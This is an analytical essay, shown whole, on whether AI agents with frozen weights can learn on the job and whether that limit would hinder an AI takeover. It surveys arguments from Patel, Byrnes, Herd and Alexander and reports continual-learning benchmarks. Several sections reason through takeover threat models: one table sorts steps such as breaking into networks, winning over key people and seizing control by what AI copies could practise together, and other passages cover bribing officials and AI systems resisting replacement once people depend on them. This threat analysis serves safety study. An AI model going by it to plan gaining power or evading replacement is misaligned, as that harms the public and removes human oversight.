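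Patel separates two properties of a task that matter for feedback. A task is verifiable if somebody can check the result, and "grindable" if thousands of copies of a model can attempt it from an identical starting point. Ordering an item from a website is verifiable, yet by mid-2026 models had improved much more slowly at using websites than at programming. Patel thinks an underrated reason is that a developer can give a thousand agents identical copies of some code, whereas Amazon would detect and block a thousand agents practising on its checkout page. Developers can build imitations of common websites instead, but this takes a lot of labour.

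An AI that tried to seize power would learn whether it had succeeded, but it could not master the task through repeated practice. It could not return to the day before to see which of its actions had made the difference, and a failed attempt would put everyone on guard.

One possible way round this is for the model to build a simulation of its situation and train in it. Patel calls this "dreaming" and considers it much more speculative than the other methods he discusses. His precedent is EfficientZero, a game-playing system. Given two hours with an Atari game that neither had seen before, it would probably beat a person, because it plays dozens of simulated steps for each real one. But an Atari game is easier to simulate well than a cabinet meeting, because a simulated meeting would be only as good as the model's predictions of what the ministers would do.

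People have led successful coups without having practised on many earlier ones. They relied on related experience, such as commanding soldiers and judging whom to trust. The rarity of feedback on takeover attempts would therefore rule out an AI takeover only if the AI could not transfer skill from the things it can practise.

### Whether a frozen-weight system could gain the skill

Byrnes holds the premise about frozen weights most firmly, although his claim is about language models in general. He thinks they will never be able to write a business plan, found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help, whatever software or further training developers add. If people were like current AIs, he says, they could do narrow parts of running a company, but angels would have to keep stepping in to assign tasks and hold the project together. Humans play that role for AIs,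 so it is hard to see how an AI could take over from them. Byrnes states his claim as a belief, though, and expressly declines to argue for it in that essay.

Seth Herd, who spent more than two decades studying how the brain performs complex cognition, made continuous learning part of his definition of *Real AGI* (2024). His reason is that a system needs to learn as it goes in order to think about topics outside its training data. He counted at least four kinds of learning in people:

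- working memory;
- memory for particular events;
- gradual changes to knowledge and habits;
- learning from reward.

Herd counted "one and a fraction" kinds of memory in language-model agents. The context window served as working memory, and searchable stores of text were a poor version of memory for events. He thought developers could add the missing kinds fairly easily compared with building a language model, and that hoping AI would stay incomplete was wishful thinking.

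According to Patel, AI companies are betting that a model can become general enough before release. They train it on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of environments, hoping it will learn to work through unfamiliar problems for weeks. Optimists about this plan accept that models are about a million times less sample-efficient than people during training, but point out that the developer only has to train the model once to use it in billions of sessions. They care about how efficiently the finished model learns within a session, which has been improving. Like Amodei, they think a long enough context might make changes to the weights unnecessary.

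Patel asks whether such an agent, placed in Texas politics in 1948, could give better advice than Johnson about winning his Senate seat, or build SpaceX with $100 million in 2002. He calls this an open empirical question and is doubtful. Part of his evidence is Amodei's remark that a model trained on short contexts may get worse when run on long ones. Patel argues that if skill doesn't carry over from short tasks to long ones, it is unlikely to carry over from office tasks to founding a business. He admits that he may be reading too much into the remark. A model's trouble with long inputs is also only loosely related to its judgement about people.

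Evidence could settle part of this question. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan was asked about skills transferring from games, code and other simulated settings to areas where data is hard to collect. He said that either significant generalisation from games to more open-ended tasks or truly convincing simulations would count strongly against his thesis that AI progress has a speed limit. A useful test for the takeover argument would be whether training a model on simulated negotiations makes it better at real ones with people it has never met.

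### What pooled experience can do

Even if each copy of an AI learns slowly, many copies can learn quickly together. The time they need is roughly

weeks = F / (N × r)

where F is the number of pieces of feedback the skill requires, N is the number of copies whose experience can be combined, and r is how many useful pieces each copy receives per week. The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose that a person masters a skill after 200 pieces of feedback and an AI needs 20,000, and that each job provides four a week.

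- One person needs 200 / 4 = 50 weeks, or about a year.
- With 5,000 copies in 5,000 similar jobs, the AI needs 20,000 / (5,000 × 4) = 1 week.
- In a single institution that provides four pieces a week, the AI needs 20,000 / 4 = 5,000 weeks, or about 96 years.

Adding copies does not speed up learning in the single institution, because it still provides only four lessons a week. Sample efficiency therefore matters most where experience can't be pooled. Elsewhere, a hundred copies are enough to make up for the AI's hundredfold disadvantage.

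Most real skills are partly general and partly local. If 90% of the AI's 20,000 pieces could come from elsewhere, it would still need 2,000 from this institution, which would take almost ten years. To keep up with the person, it would have to reduce the local part to 200 pieces, or 1% of the total.

The result also depends heavily on how much more feedback the AI needs than a person does. If the millionfold gap in training applied to feedback at work, the AI would need 200 million pieces of feedback, and 5,000 copies would take about 192 years to collect them, even with perfect pooling. If the AI learned from its context as efficiently as a person, it would need only 200 pieces, and a single copy could keep up. Both assumptions are extreme, and most of the disagreement about whether AI systems could learn how a particular institution works in time to use it concerns ratios between these two.

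Pooling also needs a way to combine the lessons. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel reports Millidge's suggestion that specialised agents might do different jobs and return what they learn to a central "hive mind" model. In a comment on that essay, the reader who described the copies as one collective learner suggested that the collective could notice which skill it lacked, do the equivalent of thousands of engineers' work to build practice environments, and then train on them. An AI trying to gain power could prepare the same way for any step it could imitate or attempt in many places.

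The table sorts the main steps of a takeover by how much learning on the job would help with them. The sorting is a rough judgement, since nobody has data on AI takeovers.

| Step | What copies could learn together | What they could not |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking into networks | Flaws in widely used software, and attacks on practice networks | How one alert team of defenders will respond |
| Earning money | What sells, from thousands of customers and markets | How to run one large company through a crisis |
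| AI research | Results from many small experiments | Lessons from the largest training runs, which are few and expensive |
| Winning over key people | General persuasion, from conversations with many users | Whom a particular general trusts, and how to approach him the first time |
| Seizing control | Parts that can be simulated | How everyone reacts on the day |
| Holding power | Routine administration, once many offices use the same system | How to handle a revolt unlike earlier ones |

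Winning over key people and seizing control are most like the single institution in the example. An AI might avoid some of the learning by recruiting somebody who already has the knowledge. A bribed official knows whom the general trusts, just as the bookkeeper knows about the £10,000 limit. The AI would need to be good at recruiting, which copies could practise on many people at once. It would also depend on accomplices who might betray it, and learning whether to trust each accomplice is again a local problem.

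### Obtaining the missing ability first

The four premises describe a system whose weights stay frozen throughout. But an AI that was good at research could invent a better way of learning, or train a successor that had one, before it tried anything that required knowledge of a particular institution. AI research is one of the steps where feedback is relatively fast. In that case, the inability of today's models to learn on the job would offer little protection, even if ruling a country requires it.

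In *Will LLM agents become the first takeover-capable AGIs?*, Herd (2025) put that question to readers of the forum LessWrong. Vladimir Nesov answered that reliable agency might be enough to keep a cycle of self-improvement going in an AI that works like an engineer, using tools well and following established methods, but cannot come up with important new ideas. Over time, the cycle might produce the abilities the AI lacked at first. It might fail, however, if a missing ability requires the kind of new idea the AI can't come up with.

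Byrnes expects language models to help researchers find the next kind of AI only as other tools have, like Google or the programming library PyTorch. He used the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem that was still unsolved when he wrote in 2025, to show that a simple answer can stay hidden for years despite a large reward. AI helped to prove it in November 2026, so his comparison with Google now looks far too modest for well-defined problems. His example of causal inference holds up better. Researchers were confused for decades about how to infer causes from data, until Judea Pearl and others provided a simple framework. If learning is a problem of that kind, the hard part is finding the right way to think about it, and success in proving theorems is weaker evidence that AI can do that.

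Byrnes's view is no reason to relax. He expects the new kind of AI to need little computation, and thinks one gaming graphics card might be enough to train a system as capable as a person. He guesses that once it does anything impressive, reaching superintelligence will take between zero and thirty more person-years of work. A thousand automated researchers working at human speed could do thirty person-years in eleven days. He expects such an AI to work out unfamiliar jobs for itself, as people do but much better and faster, so it would not need to spend months in each institution. He thinks it will probably arrive in 5 to 25 years, but has little confidence in those numbers.

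Scott Alexander (2026), in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, argues that the wait may be short even if today's methods can't produce AGI. He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb by which something that has lasted t years can be expected to last about t more. The essay gives no formula, but his figures match a simple version of the rule:

chance of a comparable advance within s years = s / (t + s)

The transformer appeared in 2017, nine years before Alexander wrote. The rule gives the next advance of that size even odds of arriving within nine years and a 25% chance within three, since 3 / (9 + 3) = 0.25. Alexander dates modern deep learning, the training of large many-layered networks, to 2010. For another advance of that size, the rule gives even odds within sixteen years and a 25% chance within about five. He points out that people who think language models are sufficient for AGI expect it in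 about the same three to five years.

The answer depends on how large an advance learning on the job would be. Alexander's list of landmarks also includes the step-by-step reasoning that developers added to models in 2024. If learning on the job is an advance of that size, the same rule gives a 25% chance of achieving it within eight months. If it is as fundamental as the multi-layer network of 1967, the rule gives a 25% chance within about twenty years.

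Lindy's Law uses no information about the problem itself, and it would have done poorly in the past. In 1976, nine years after the multi-layer network, it would have given a 50% chance of the next landmark by 1985, but on Alexander's list that landmark came in 2010. The rule would have given a delay that long about a 21% chance, so this one case doesn't refute it, but it does show how wide the range of likely dates is. Alexander thinks progress will be faster than the rule suggests because the number of AI researchers has grown so quickly and AI itself will soon contribute.

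He also expects little delay between discovery and use. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but developers spent most of that time building larger systems, and the large data centres now exist. He thinks that if progress with current methods stopped, companies would spend a few months trying existing proposals and then continue from where they had stopped. This is fairly plausible for learning on the job, because Patel finds many working ideas for extending a model's memory and doubts that the model's architecture is the main obstacle. Some researchers are already pursuing alternatives while the current approach still works, and Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* reports large investments in these alternatives.

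Alexander is writing about AGI in general and doesn't address the four premises, but his argument makes them less reassuring. Even if a takeover would require learning on the job, a 25% chance that AI systems gain this ability within a few years is too high for governments to plan as though they never will.

### Control through dependence

The premises also assume that an AI has to take power from people who are trying to keep it. People might instead hand over control gradually. For example, a company might let an AI system handle its purchasing because the system is cheaper, and its competitors might follow. Officials might come to rely on AI advice that they no longer have time to check. After some years, the people nominally in charge may be unable to run their organisations without the systems. If those systems then act against human wishes, switching them off may cause more disruption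 than anyone is willing to accept.

Frozen weights are less of an obstacle on this route. Staff explain how the institution works, or reorganise it to suit the software. Feedback is plentiful because each step is an ordinary purchase that thousands of other customers also make. The developer retrains the model between releases, so each release can improve on the last even though no model learns on the job. There may be little organised opposition to adapt to, since most of the people involved want the systems to work.

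However, people can depend on AI systems without being ruled by them, just as they depend on electricity, and a government that can replace its AI supplier still makes the final decisions. Dependence would become a takeover only if the systems had aims of their own and could coordinate well enough to resist being replaced. They would then face opponents after all, but they might already control so much that those opponents had few ways left to stop them.

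Learning on the job would speed up the handover of work to AI, because firms would trust an AI with more of their work if it improved like a good employee. If Patel is right that models that can't learn on the job make poor employees, firms will keep people in many positions for longer, and those people could notice trouble and take the work back. That protection lasts only as long as firms keep enough experienced staff to do the work without AI.

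## Whether stored notes can replace changes to the weights

A firm that replaces experienced staff with a frozen-weight AI has to put what those staff know into text. Some writers think good notes can do nearly everything that changing the weights would do. Steven Byrnes thinks notes can hold new facts but not a new way of thinking. If he is right, frozen weights limit what an AI can learn to do, however good its notes are.

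### Why Byrnes thinks the weights have to change

Byrnes's main example of real learning in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* is AlphaZero, a game-playing program from 2017. It uses one procedure to choose moves and another to permanently change its weights so that it chooses better moves later. It starts from random weights and reaches expert play without copying an expert. Byrnes puts learning in the human brain in the same broad class. He complains that people who discuss language models often treat continual learning as keeping track of information, a problem that a longer context might fix. He argues that no set of notes could replace the twenty years in which a 15-year-old becomes a world expert, and that no context window could turn GPT-2 into GPT-5.

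Byrnes uses a thought experiment to question whether language models can pick up how to learn by training on the writing of people who were themselves learning. A reinforcement-learning program gets better at the Atari game Breakout over a million steps, and a transformer trains on the record until it can predict the program's next move. The developer then freezes the transformer's weights and lets it play on its own. The original program could go on to find strategies that appear nowhere in the record, but Byrnes thinks the transformer could not.

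In the notation used earlier, and leaving out stored state, the program's weights after n updates are

θₙ = U(… U(U(θ₀, e₀), e₁) …, eₙ₋₁)

Each update depends on the result of the previous one. The imitator's weights are fixed, so it would have to reproduce the effect of all n updates in its activations, the temporary numbers a network computes while it processes an input. Real training can only find the transformer that comes closest to doing this, whereas an ideal learner with unlimited computing power could search every possible program and find the one that produced the moves, including its update rule. Byrnes concludes that the only practical way to get the result of millions of updates is to make them by changing the weights, and a system that does so is no longer imitating.

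Byrnes imagines a group of brilliant people sealed inside a simulated world for a hundred years, borrowing Amodei's phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter". They would come out with new sciences and new schools of philosophy. Language models with frozen weights would have to keep each new field in their notes and build the next one on top of it. Byrnes accepts that in-context learning can mimic a few weight updates, so future models might match what the people do in their first minute, when nobody has time to learn much. He does not think the models could match what the people do in a century, even with an unlimited context.

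### A textbook in the context window

In the discussion under his post, Byrnes imagines a developer who removes linear algebra, and everything that depends on it, from a model's training data, then puts several linear algebra textbooks into the model's context. He predicts that the model could not answer tricky questions that go beyond the books.

His reason is that a transformer has a fixed stack of layers, and information passes up the stack once for each token the model writes. Understanding eigenvectors requires some grasp of matrix multiplication, which requires a grasp of matrices, and Byrnes thinks the model runs out of layers before it can work through such a chain. A student reading the same books can understand in the fourth week a sentence that baffled her in the first, because her brain changes as she reads. The model's weights stay the same, so it has to process the books from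 scratch for every new token.

One reader objected that reasoning models write down intermediate steps and read them back. With L layers and T tokens of written reasoning, the longest possible chain of computation grows from L steps to L × T. A model with 100 layers that writes 10,000 tokens could in principle take a million steps in sequence. However, results from later layers reach earlier layers only through the tokens the model writes. If the model chooses each token from a vocabulary of 100,000, a token carries at most log₂(100,000) ≈ 17 bits. Byrnes answered that the model's written reasoning is like more pages of the textbook, which the model will understand no better than the rest. The reader thought reinforcement learning could teach a model to write explanations suited to its own early layers, and to try another explanation when one failed.

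The limit on layers is real, but it applies only to a single pass. Whether a model can come to understand a new concept over many passes depends on how compactly text can express that concept to it, and neither side has measured this.

Byrnes's view is also hard to test against everyday successes. When another reader pointed to programming tasks that take a person eight hours, he replied that someone who had read two billion lines of code could do them without learning anything new. He could attribute almost any success to training, so useful evidence has to come from models that lack the relevant concepts.

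Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a model with 13 billion weights, trained on English text from before 1931. They gave a few example functions in Python, a programming language from 1991, to models trained on such text and asked them to write new ones, with a hundred attempts at each problem. The models did far worse than models of the same design trained on web text. Every correct program was a single simple line or a small change to an example. In the most impressive case, a model received a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places, and wrote the decoder by changing a plus to a minus.

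This is weak evidence for Byrnes's view. The models were small, their training data included some badly scanned books, and a model learns less from a handful of examples than from a textbook. Results also improved slowly with scale, which we would have no reason to expect from his argument.

Larger models do better when the new material uses familiar concepts. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,899 expert-written tasks that depend on unfamiliar material in the context, such as the laws of an invented country. Ten leading models solved 17.2% of the tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. Without the context, the rate fell below 1%, so the models were using what they had just read. They solved only 11.8% of the tasks in the category that includes working out laws from experimental data.

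Many of the failures came from ignoring the context. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traces 95.5% of the requirements it examined to the task or its context, so the information was nearly always available. The failures therefore look more like oversights than a lack of layers, and newer models may make fewer of them. But passing such a test would not refute Byrnes, because even an invented legal system has courts and precedents, which every model has already learned about.

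### The case for notes

*When Memories Get Good*, a LessWrong post, argues for what it calls prosaic continual learning, in which a model writes two kinds of text after each task. Short memories, such as a company's preference for German, stay in the model's context permanently. Longer documentation of what the model did and learned goes into files, which it can open when needed about as quickly as a person recalls a particular event.

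The post includes a rough calculation of how long the space would last. A model with a window of one million tokens keeps half of it free for the current task. It does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of memories for each:

(1,000,000 − 500,000) / (10 × 1,000) = 50 days

If most memories just point to a file, 1,000 tokens a day might be enough, and the space would last 500 days. By then the developer will have released a better model, which inherits the notes and compresses them. Context windows may also grow. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* estimates that they have grown by a factor of 30 a year, but warns that very long inputs could be too slow or expensive without much better hardware and algorithms.

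The author blames the poor quality of current notes on models' lack of skill at writing them. To write a good note, a model must work out what it knows that a fresh copy would not, and guess how that copy will react to the note. Developers could train this skill directly by letting one copy do a task and write notes, giving the notes to another copy, and rewarding their combined performance. Most of the second copy's tasks would resemble the first copy's, but about a tenth would be unrelated, so that models also learn when to ignore a note. The author had not tried this.

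On this view, people need to move memories into long-term storage because they can hold only about ten things in mind at once. A worker whose working memory never filled up might not need to. The analogy holds for facts such as the £10,000 limit, but it leaves out Byrnes's point that a person who has studied a subject for years can understand sentences she could not before.

The post's author concedes that real gains in intelligence come only with the next model. The author would also count hourly model releases as continual learning, but the developer would then be changing the weights every hour, so notes would not have replaced those changes.

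Letta, a company that sells software for agents with memory, made a more practical argument in December 2025. In Letta's *Continual Learning*, the aim is to keep an agent's average error low over a long series of tasks T₁ to T_N:

(1/N) Σ ℓ((Cᵢ, θᵢ), Tᵢ)

where ℓ measures the error on one task and C is the agent's context, including its instructions, tools and learned notes. Changing either θ or C can reduce the error. Letta prefers C because people can read learned text, undo a bad change and move the text to a new model, whereas lessons in the weights are lost when a customer switches models. Text also makes better use of feedback. A bookkeeper's explanation can go straight into a note, while reinforcement learning usually reduces an attempt to a single score. And if a developer trains one shared model on many customers' work, it may leak one customer's secrets to another.

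These are good reasons for a business to use notes first, but they don't show that notes can hold everything worth learning. Letta itself expects developers to eventually train the contents of notes into the weights, mainly for efficiency. It has also become more critical of current models. In June 2026, Letta's *Towards Agents That Learn* reported that the memories these models write become generic after repeated rewriting, or are too specific to help with other tasks, and don't reliably change an agent's behaviour. Letta proposes training a separate model to write memories, much as the LessWrong post did. The same article says that models trained only on text from before 1930 can learn to program in Python from context alone. If this refers to the results Levine and colleagues published, it overstates them, because the programs were one line long.

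Herd's position lies between these views. *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (2025) compares a frozen model to a person with severe amnesia, who could do simple office work from written instructions but would keep having trouble with exceptions. Herd expected agents to combine notes and searchable records with fine-tuning for skills and important knowledge. He thought general incompetence was the main thing holding agents back, and that it also made them bad at deciding what to learn.

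Much of this disagreement arises because the two sides have different tasks in mind. The advocates of notes are mostly thinking of a model that works for one company, with new releases every few months. Byrnes is thinking of a sealed group that receives no new models and must invent its own sciences. Most of the local knowledge that a takeover might require, such as whom a general trusts, is closer to what the company's model must learn and would fit in a note. AI research is harder to match to either case. The reader who debated Byrnes suggested that AI systems could automate it without learning anything as deep as linear algebra, because many improvements need only ideas that researchers already have.

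### A comparison of eight methods

Researchers at Berkeley and elsewhere directly compared both kinds of learning in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (July 2026). They used Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with its reasoning mode off. The model learned from a series of stages, one at a time, and in most settings the researchers then tested it on earlier and later stages as well as the current one.

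Two of the eight methods do not change the weights. GEPA repeatedly rewrites the model's instructions and keeps the versions that score best, while ACE maintains a written playbook. Four others retrain all the weights, including SDFT, which uses the model's previous version as a teacher to limit forgetting, and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. The last two compress material into small additions or temporary changes to the model, and they rarely helped it learn anything new.

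| Setting | Learning in text | Learning in weights |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use, then finance, then biology | GEPA improved by almost 40% on finance, then lost nearly all of it during biology | SDFT finished at or above its starting level in all three |
| Facts that changed on Wikipedia over three months | GEPA learned the most changed facts, but its score on unchanged ones fell from 0.32 to 0.26 | SDFT's score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15; GRPO learned some changes without that damage |
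| Predicting share prices from annual reports, 2015–2020 | GEPA and ACE got worse on future years | SDFT reached about 62% on future years; GRPO got worse |
| Linked tasks in a Gmail-like app | ACE raised a 32-billion-weight model's success on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5% | Fine-tuning on a stronger model's work raised Qwen3-8B from 0% to 40% |

The researchers conclude that prompt-based methods alone are insufficient in most settings. Their clearest evidence comes from learning three subjects in sequence, where SDFT accumulated skills and GEPA lost earlier skills as it gained new ones. But GEPA and ACE each carried a single text from subject to subject and put it before every task, so advice about biology could displace advice about finance. The experiment did not test the LessWrong proposal, which is to keep separate files and open the relevant one. The scoring also gave no credit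 for correct answers in the wrong format, so some of the apparent forgetting may have been a failure to format answers correctly.

Two other results are weaker than they look. Many of the Wikipedia changes were only formatting edits. When the researchers removed these and gave partial credit, SDFT no longer damaged unchanged facts, though it did not learn the changed ones either. GRPO and another reinforcement-learning method did somewhat better, scoring 0.22 on the final set of changed facts, against 0.17 for the untrained model. The share-price test had only 50 reports per year, so chance alone typically moves one year's accuracy by about seven points.

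Both kinds of learning helped on the Gmail tasks, which were the closest to real use. The two models differed in size and in what they learned from, so the figures do not show which kind works better. The study gives some support to Herd's mixture and to the view that one evolving page of advice is a poor substitute for training a small model. It offers little evidence for Byrnes's larger claim because none of its tasks required a new system of interlocking concepts.

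### Results that would decide the dispute

Nobody has run the linear algebra experiment with a large reasoning model. A good version would use two copies of a model that had never been trained on the subject. One would keep its weights frozen and work for weeks with textbooks, tools and its own notes. The other would also train on the textbooks and its own work. Examiners would regularly give both copies problems that go beyond the books. If the frozen copy improved as much as the other, Byrnes would be wrong about what a context can hold. If it stopped improving while the other continued, notes would have a limit that better note-writing had not overcome. Both might stop improving if Byrnes is right to doubt that language models can invent useful concepts and train them into their own weights without help.

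Byrnes proposes a simpler test of whether a frozen model can learn how to learn. Researchers would train it on a record of a program learning a game, cut off well before the program mastered it, and see whether the model went on to beat the best play in the record. He says none of the papers he has read that claim this kind of learning report such a result. A reader offered one as a counterexample, then agreed that he had misread its graph. Another reader trained a small network to imitate a simple rule for choosing among slot machines. The network trained on runs of 50 steps and kept learning up to step 100, which shows that a network can imitate a learning rule if the rule is simple enough.

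For ordinary jobs, a cheaper comparison would be enough. A firm could give its notes and records to a copy of a model with frozen weights, fine-tune a second copy on the same material, and track both through several months of unfamiliar cases. If the fine-tuned copy did better by a steady margin, the frozen copy might only be using its notes badly. If the margin kept growing, even when developers had trained the frozen copy beforehand to write and use notes well, that would be much better evidence that the weights have to change.

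## Benchmarks of whether frozen-weight agents improve with experience

In 2026, several research groups measured how much agents with frozen weights improve as they work. To separate learning from prior ability, researchers have to compare an agent's score on a later assignment with how the same agent would have done on that assignment without the earlier experience. The score alone isn't enough, because an agent that scores well may have been able to do the assignment from the start, and one that scores badly may have improved but been given a harder assignment.

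### Scores with and without a history

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) built *Continual Learning Bench* around that comparison. (It is unrelated to Dou and colleagues' *CL-bench*.) An agent works through a series of related problems and has to discover what they have in common. In one series, it answers 40 questions about a database of Amazon product reviews. The researchers gave the columns cryptic names and stored prices in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question. A correct answer after q queries earns 1 − q/15 and a wrong answer earns nothing, so an agent that remembers how the database works scores higher. After question 20, the researchers change the database. For example, they add a column of updated electronics prices but leave the old one in place to mislead any agent that trusts its earlier notes.

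Each agent does the series in two ways, once keeping its history and once starting afresh at every problem. If r_history and r_fresh are its average rewards and r_max is the highest possible reward, then

gain = (r_history − r_fresh) / (r_max − r_fresh)

The numerator is what experience added, and the denominator is the most it could have added. On the database questions, Claude Code running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 model averaged 0.551 with its history and 0.205 without it:

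gain = (0.551 − 0.205) / (1 − 0.205) ≈ 0.44

Experience therefore gave it 44% of the available improvement. Across all six series, the best average gain was only 25.4%, achieved by Sonnet 4.6 with no memory software and its whole history left in the context window. The published totals show that the gains behind this average were uneven.

| Series | What the agent can discover | Gain |
|---|---|---|
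| Forecasting furniture sales | Growth rates that similar products and stores share | 71% |
| Querying the database | What the columns mean and how each table stores prices | 25% |
| Monitoring a radio band | Which transmitters exist, including silent ones | 24% |
| Fixing bugs in two code libraries | Where the main code and the tests are | 23% |
| Estimating patients' survival | Factors that predict survival across five studies | 7% |
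| Playing poker | The opponent's fixed habits | 3% |

Without the sales forecasts, the average would be 16%. The gain on these forecasts is also the hardest to call learning, because much of it may come from having kept old sales data. Each year the agent sees the past year's sales from one of three stores, and any files it saved earlier remain in its workspace. An agent with a history can therefore fit its forecast to several years of data, while a fresh one has a single year from a single store.

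Poker is closer to the conditions that matter for a takeover, because the agent has to understand an opponent. The opponent switches between three fixed styles, one of which is to call every bet. It never adjusts to how the agent plays, so a real opponent would be harder to beat. The most successful agent won 343 big blinds (a standard betting unit) over 120 hands, whereas the researchers estimate that an expert who knew each style would have won about 1,140. Sonnet 4.6 won 317 when it started afresh at every hand, but keeping a notepad reduced its winnings by almost two-thirds, to 115.

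The survival estimates show what can happen without feedback. The agent reads a series of studies of an invented disease and receives no score between them. At the fifteenth study, one agent decided that 28 of the 36 patient groups whose survival it had to estimate belonged to another study. It gave all 28 the same figures, even though it had already seen data on the relevant variables in earlier studies.

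Agents that did get feedback sometimes overreacted to it. One agent decided it had overestimated demand for a bed frame in New York, and forecast flat sales of about 230 a year. A year later it decided it had underestimated demand for the bed frame, and forecast that sales would grow 16% a year, to 580. Its overall score barely changed between the two forecasts, from 0.945 to 0.936.

A large gain can also come from a low baseline. On the survival estimates, Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the lowest score of the twelve systems but the largest gain, because it scored even lower without its history. Anyone choosing an agent for a job would need to look at both the score and the gain.

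Most of the dedicated memory software did worse than keeping the full history. ACE, the playbook method from the Berkeley comparison, gained 8.6% and cost about twice as much to run as the best system. Memory software did help with looking up facts. On the database questions, GPT-5.4 gained 36% with Mem0, which extracts facts from each step and retrieves the ten most relevant, compared with 24% with the full history.

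*Continual Learning Bench* appeared at ICML, a major machine-learning conference, but its results are already old. In late November, Snorkel AI's leaderboard for the benchmark still listed the same twelve systems, with no GPT-6 or Claude Fable model and no human scores. None of the twelve updates its weights, so the results can't yet show whether updating them would help.

### Five assignments in a row

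The tasks in *Continual Learning Exam* are much closer to professional work. The 120 tasks cover 89 roles, and each is a series of five assignments in which the agent must pass one to receive the next. One task concerns a team whose chip uses an old version of Ibex, an open-source processor core.

1. The agent compares the old core with the latest version and lists the bug fixes that matter for the team's chip.
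2. A colleague asks whether the chip's count of completed instructions can be trusted. The agent uses its list of fixes to explain the errors, and measures them in a simulation.
3. The team decides to keep the old core and patch it. One fix needs a signal that the old core lacks, as the agent should have found in the first assignment, so it has to adapt the fix and then rerun its earlier tests.
4. A security architect wants to know which security fixes matter on this core. The agent has to demonstrate this while keeping its earlier patches working.
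5. Customers need notices about faults in two chips already on sale, one of them with an even older core. The agent reruns its tests on that core and corrects an existing draft wherever the measurements disagree with it.

The later assignments are easier for an agent that still has the list, the patches and the tests. These files remain available even if the harness saves no lessons, just as the split invoice remains in the accounting system. Of the 120 ladders, 88 refer to files from an earlier level.

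The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 42.2% of the 600 levels when it had one attempt at each. In a separate run, systems received feedback and one retry after a failed attempt, and the same system passed 47.7% of the levels and finished 28 ladders (23.3%). Across 17 combinations of model and harness, feedback and a retry added a median of 5.3 percentage points. Sonnet 5 improved far more than most, from 27.0% to 40.2%, and finished 23 ladders instead of 8.

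The low pass rates say little about learning, because the test is hard for other reasons. A submission passes only if it satisfies every item on a checklist, which has 19 items on average at the first level and 37 at the fifth. Suppose an agent gets each item right 97% of the time, and that its mistakes are independent. Its chances of passing are

first level: 0.97¹⁹ ≈ 56%

fifth level: 0.97³⁷ ≈ 32%

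Mistakes in real work tend to cluster, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they show how a careful agent could fail most of the later levels without forgetting anything. Grading errors add to the problem, because one wrong mark is enough to fail a good submission, and the AI grading agent disagreed with human graders on 23 of 732 checklist items. A failure also ends the ladder, and all higher levels count as failed.

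With a retry allowed, the median system passed 55% of the second levels it reached and 80% of the fifth levels, but this increase may not come from learning. An agent reaches the fifth level only on ladders where it has passed every earlier level, which are probably the ones that suit it best. The median system reached the fifth level on just 14 ladders.

The 5.3 points from feedback aren't evidence of lasting improvement either. The agent is told which section of the checklist it failed and then repairs the same piece of work. Some second attempts would have succeeded without any feedback. A successful retry also opens up later levels, some of which the agent could have passed all along. A better baseline would be a run in which the researchers wiped the harness's memory before each ladder. The CLE Team describe this experiment but give no results, so their figures measure how well agents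 handle connected assignments but don't show how much the agents learned.

The software around a frozen model makes a large difference to its score. With a retry allowed, the same six models averaged 28.2% in Hermes-Agent and 16.8% in OpenClaw, both open harnesses. Better memory may explain part of the gap, but the harnesses differ in other ways too.

### Verdicts and corrections

In the invoicing case, the assistant learned from the client's rejection that it had made a mistake, but it learned what to do instead only from the bookkeeper's explanation. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) measured how much each kind of feedback helps. Their agents handled 97 requests from bank customers played by another AI model. All the agents could search about 700 bank policy documents.

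Each agent attempted the same 97 requests in each of four rounds. After each conversation, an agent with a memory could write down a rule about what to do in that situation. In one version of the experiment, it learned only whether it had succeeded, while in another it also saw the correct sequence of actions after each failure. The table gives average success over all four rounds.

| Model | No memory | Verdict only | Verdict and correction |
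|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6.4% | 10.3% | 17.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8% | Not tested | 39.7% |

These averages understate the improvement, because the memory was empty when the first round began. With corrections, Mistral Large went from 9 successful requests in the first round to 23 in the last, and Sonnet 5 went from 26 to 48. Without a memory, neither model improved from round to round. This is good evidence that frozen-weight agents can learn from feedback, and that they learn much more from an explanation than from a verdict. Without a memory, Mistral Large never succeeded at 84 of the requests. It learned to handle 5 of them from verdicts and 22 from corrections.

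The agent retained what it learned from verdicts better than what it learned from corrections. After a success, Mistral Large succeeded again in the next round 88% of the time if it had learned from verdicts alone, and 65% of the time if it had received corrections. This is probably because an agent given only verdicts keeps solutions it found itself, which it is more likely to be able to repeat. Even with corrections, Sonnet 5 failed half the requests in the last round, although by then it could have received the correct actions for a request up to three times.

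The feedback was easier to learn from than workplace feedback would be, because it came from a program that was never wrong and arrived right after the conversation. The same requests also appeared in both rounds, so a correction in the first nearly gave away the answer in the second, although the simulated customer's wording varied.

Mistral Large's success rate rose from 6.4% to 28.9% when it read notes written by Sonnet 5, well above the 17.0% it reached with its own notes. This is encouraging for pooled learning because it shows that written lessons can pass between models from different companies. Tablan and colleagues also argue from this result that the agents were not just looking up answers, but Mistral Large faced the same 97 requests, so notes that only recorded answers would have helped it too.

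The lessons don't seem to have carried over to new requests. By the end of the first round, the memory held rules from dozens of other requests, yet the agents succeeded about as often in that round as they did without a memory. The authors attribute this to the requests having little in common. They ran each version of the experiment only once, and they work for The Memory Company, which makes the memory system they tested.

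### Learning an unfamiliar game

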